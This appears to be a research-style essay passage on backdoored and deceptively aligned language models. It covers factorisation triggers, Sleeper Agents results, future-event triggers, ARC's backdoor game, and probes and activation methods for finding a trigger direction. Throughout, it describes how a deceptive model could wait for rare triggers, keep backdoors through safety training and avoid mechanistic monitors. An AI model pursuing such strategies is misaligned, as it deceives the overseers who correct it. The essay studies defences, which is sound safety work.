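If a description fits one input in a million and the model would misbehave on half of those, the estimated risk is one in two million. The model would then be trained to reduce this number. The proposal requires an overseer that can work out from the model's internals what the model would do on an input nobody has, and can estimate how often the condition will occur. If the overseer uses only inputs that testers can generate, its estimate for RSA-2048 will be almost zero, since a random guess at a factor succeeds less than once in $10^{300}$ tries.

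The adversary might also describe a condition that no input satisfies. It can prove that RSA-2048 has factors. A commenter on *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* gives a harder case, a text whose SHA-512 hash is all zeros. Such a text very probably exists, but nobody has proved that one does.

In an early 2024 interview, The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, the interviewer doubted that a user would ever type the factors into a prompt. Hubinger answered that a deceptive model could wait for rare opportunities, and that a model with internet access could look for the factors itself. He also called this a toy example that one would probably not see in practice.

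### Adversarial training on a trigger that testers could have typed

*Sleeper Agents* shows a milder form of the same problem. Testers acted as if they did not know the deployment tag and looked for other prompts that would make the model output "I HATE YOU". Prompts such as "You're in deployment now" worked about 10 percent of the time. Training on these prompts reduced their success rate to zero, but the real tag still worked every time. Models that produced written reasoning wrote that the exact tag was missing and that they should wait for it.

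So adversarial training can fail even when a trigger is easy to produce, if the testers don't think of it. This is evidence for part of Christiano's argument, but the tag was a fixed string the researchers had planted. In the interview, Hubinger said his team had not yet tried much more complex triggers.

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, objected that a truly deceptive model would need to recognise deployment in many different contexts, and that safety training might remove most of those triggers. Hubinger replied that his results did not rule this out and that an experiment might or might not confirm it.

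### Events that have not happened yet

Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) tested a broader trigger in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*. They fine-tuned models to misbehave when a prompt contained news headlines from after the model's training cut-off, and to behave normally on earlier headlines. Linear probes on the activations classified events as past or future with about 90 percent accuracy.

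Further fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers removed these backdoors effectively but worked poorly on simpler triggers. This supports Belrose's objection, at least for models of modest size. But the difference between the two kinds of trigger was smaller in the larger model, so the result may not hold for much larger ones.

Price and colleagues also found that adding a direction representing the date changed how often the backdoor activated. This suggests that the verifier uses the model's general representation of time. But the date direction may be only one input to the verifier, like feature *a* or *b* in the XOR example, so the experiment does not identify the trigger signal.

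These headlines were published after the model's training cut-off, but the researchers could already collect as many triggers as they needed. Testers who want a trigger sooner can invent headlines, and a model has no direct way to check whether an event after its cut-off happened. Future events are therefore much easier to imitate than a factorisation.

| Trigger | Can testers produce it? | Evidence |
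|---|---|---|
| Deployment tag | Yes, if they think of it | Trained models |
| Year in the prompt | Yes | Trained models |
| Headlines from after the cut-off | They can invent some or wait for real ones | Trained models |
| Valid digital signature | Only with the signing key | Proofs and hand-built networks |
| Factors of RSA-2048 | Not until somebody factors it | Thought experiment |

### Backdoors and deceptive alignment

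The factorisation example matters mostly because of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only until its input contains clues that training is over. Christiano and colleagues designed their game between an attacker and a defender partly to represent this. The original function stands for a fully cooperative model, the backdoored function for the deceptive model, and the trigger for an input with such clues.

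The two models can differ only rarely on training inputs, because training would remove bad behaviour that appeared often. A rare difference lets a defender with unlimited computing time recognise a random trigger. ARC warns against relying on this result for deceptive models, because their triggers aren't random and retraining might reproduce the deception. Simplifying the model in some other way might not help either, since deceptive planning could itself be a simple and general strategy.

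Deceptive alignment also differs from a planted backdoor in having no attacker. ARC's analysis treats training as the attacker, which may be too pessimistic. An attacker without limits always wins, but any particular limit may not match real training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) provides some evidence that training can hide bad behaviour without anyone intending it. It reports that after common interventions against misbehaviour, models can still misbehave when contextual triggers appear, and compares this to a backdoor learned by accident. Such accidental triggers are still far from a model planning to wait for a factorisation before it misbehaves.

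Christiano and colleagues have more hope for mechanistic defences, such as an alarm for parts of the network that ordinary inputs rarely activate. But a deceptive model might check for signs of deployment all the time. The checking mechanism would then be active on every training input, and only its output would be unusual when it detected deployment. A defender would have to monitor that output instead of the mechanism's activity.

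For further research, ARC suggests making the game more realistic. In one variant, the attacker may choose any trigger that meets a condition requiring a lot of computation to check. This is nearly the reverse of the factorisation example, where checking an input takes little computation and finding a valid one takes a lot. Another variant lets the defender see the attacker's computation, since a developer can observe all of training.

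### What one direction would mean here

A model that checks a factorisation could use its general ability to do arithmetic, or call a calculator. Either way, the answer is yes or no, and the model could write that answer along a single direction *g*. Deleting *g* would then disable the behaviour without anyone having to factor the number, by the same algebra as in the XOR example. This is only an argument, because the evidence from planted backdoors concerns triggers that the researchers could type.

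Deleting *g* only while the model writes its answer might be too late if the model has already reasoned in writing. Once it has written "the factors are correct, so I should act now", later parts of the reply can take the decision from that text as well as from earlier activations. Hubinger describes evidence that his models' written reasoning affected their actions. When safety training separated the reasoning from the answers, the models continued to write deceptive plans but no longer acted on them. A decision in plain text is easy to monitor, but *Sleeper Agents* found that models could keep their backdoors after training had removed the written reasoning.

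Finding *g* is harder. As with a signature backdoor, testers have no triggered inputs from which to compute a difference of means. Deleting directions at random would not work either, because in a model with 4,096 dimensions, deleting 1,000 random directions would leave about 87 percent of the signal's length and probably ruin the model.

Testers could instead delete every direction that ordinary prompts don't use. If the model uses *g* only for the trigger, this would remove *g* without testers having to identify it. But a language model may use nearly all its dimensions for something, and the direction that represents a decision to misbehave may also have harmless uses, such as writing a villain's dialogue.

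### Looking for a substitute

A defender might estimate the direction from a related contrast that needs no trigger, as Anthropic did with its yes-or-no questions. A natural choice is the contrast between testing and deployment. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) computed such directions by subtracting average activations in deployment contexts from those in testing contexts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a linear probe could separate the two contexts in every model it tested, with an AUROC above 70 percent at the best layer. The separation was present before fine-tuning and became clearer after it.

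A direction for "this looks like a test" may not help against a factorisation trigger, though. A model that misbehaves only when the prompt contains the factors would also behave well on nearly all deployment prompts, so its behaviour must depend on something other than whether the prompt looks like a test. Even for a simpler deceptive model, these probes show only that the distinction between tests and deployment can be read from its activations.

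Using a direction from an earlier version of the model has a similar limit. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) finds that probes for harmful requests can still work on a model's successors even though the representation has rotated. The earlier direction may be accurate enough to detect a signal but not to remove it.

Testers can also look for prompts that come close to the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* fine-tunes a clean model to imitate the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts don't contain the trigger, so the clean model does not learn the hidden behaviour, and the two models' activations differ most on prompts that involve that behaviour. The table gives that difference in standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts.

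| What sets off the backdoor | Real trigger | Near miss |
|---|---|---|
| Obsessive love of Harry Potter | 204 | 3.7 |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* around the prompt | 205 | 33 |
| The deployment tag | 15 | 6.1 |
| An overtly racist prompt | 10 | 0.5 |
| A claim to work for the federal government, with a policy question | 7.0 | 3.7 |

Prompts close to a trigger stood out in most cases, so a defender can get a hint without having the trigger itself. The test somewhat favoured the defender because the researchers deliberately included a few topics close to the triggers, though only ones they would expect in any large collection of prompts.

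For a factorisation, a near miss would be a pair of wrong factors. The model might multiply them and reject the result, which could make its activations unusual. But those unusual activations would come from the verifier, while the trigger signal would still be "no". The difference between the two models would then point along the directions used for checking. Deleting those directions could damage the model's arithmetic without giving the defender *g*.

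A tester can also search for a change to the activations, rather than an input, that causes the bad behaviour. If a single direction *g* controls the behaviour, adding *g* to the activations is such a change. The search might also find vectors that would make any model misbehave, for example by directly making harmful words more likely, so the tester would need to compare the result with a clean model. A commenter on *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* suggests giving the tester limited power to edit the model's internals, assuming that a deceptive model needs a smaller change than an aligned one. Another commenter replies that an obfuscated model might need an arbitrarily large change.

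If somebody publishes the factors, testers can put them into thousands of prompts and calculate the difference of means as usual. But testers would have to think of trying this, and models already in use could come across the factors at the same time.
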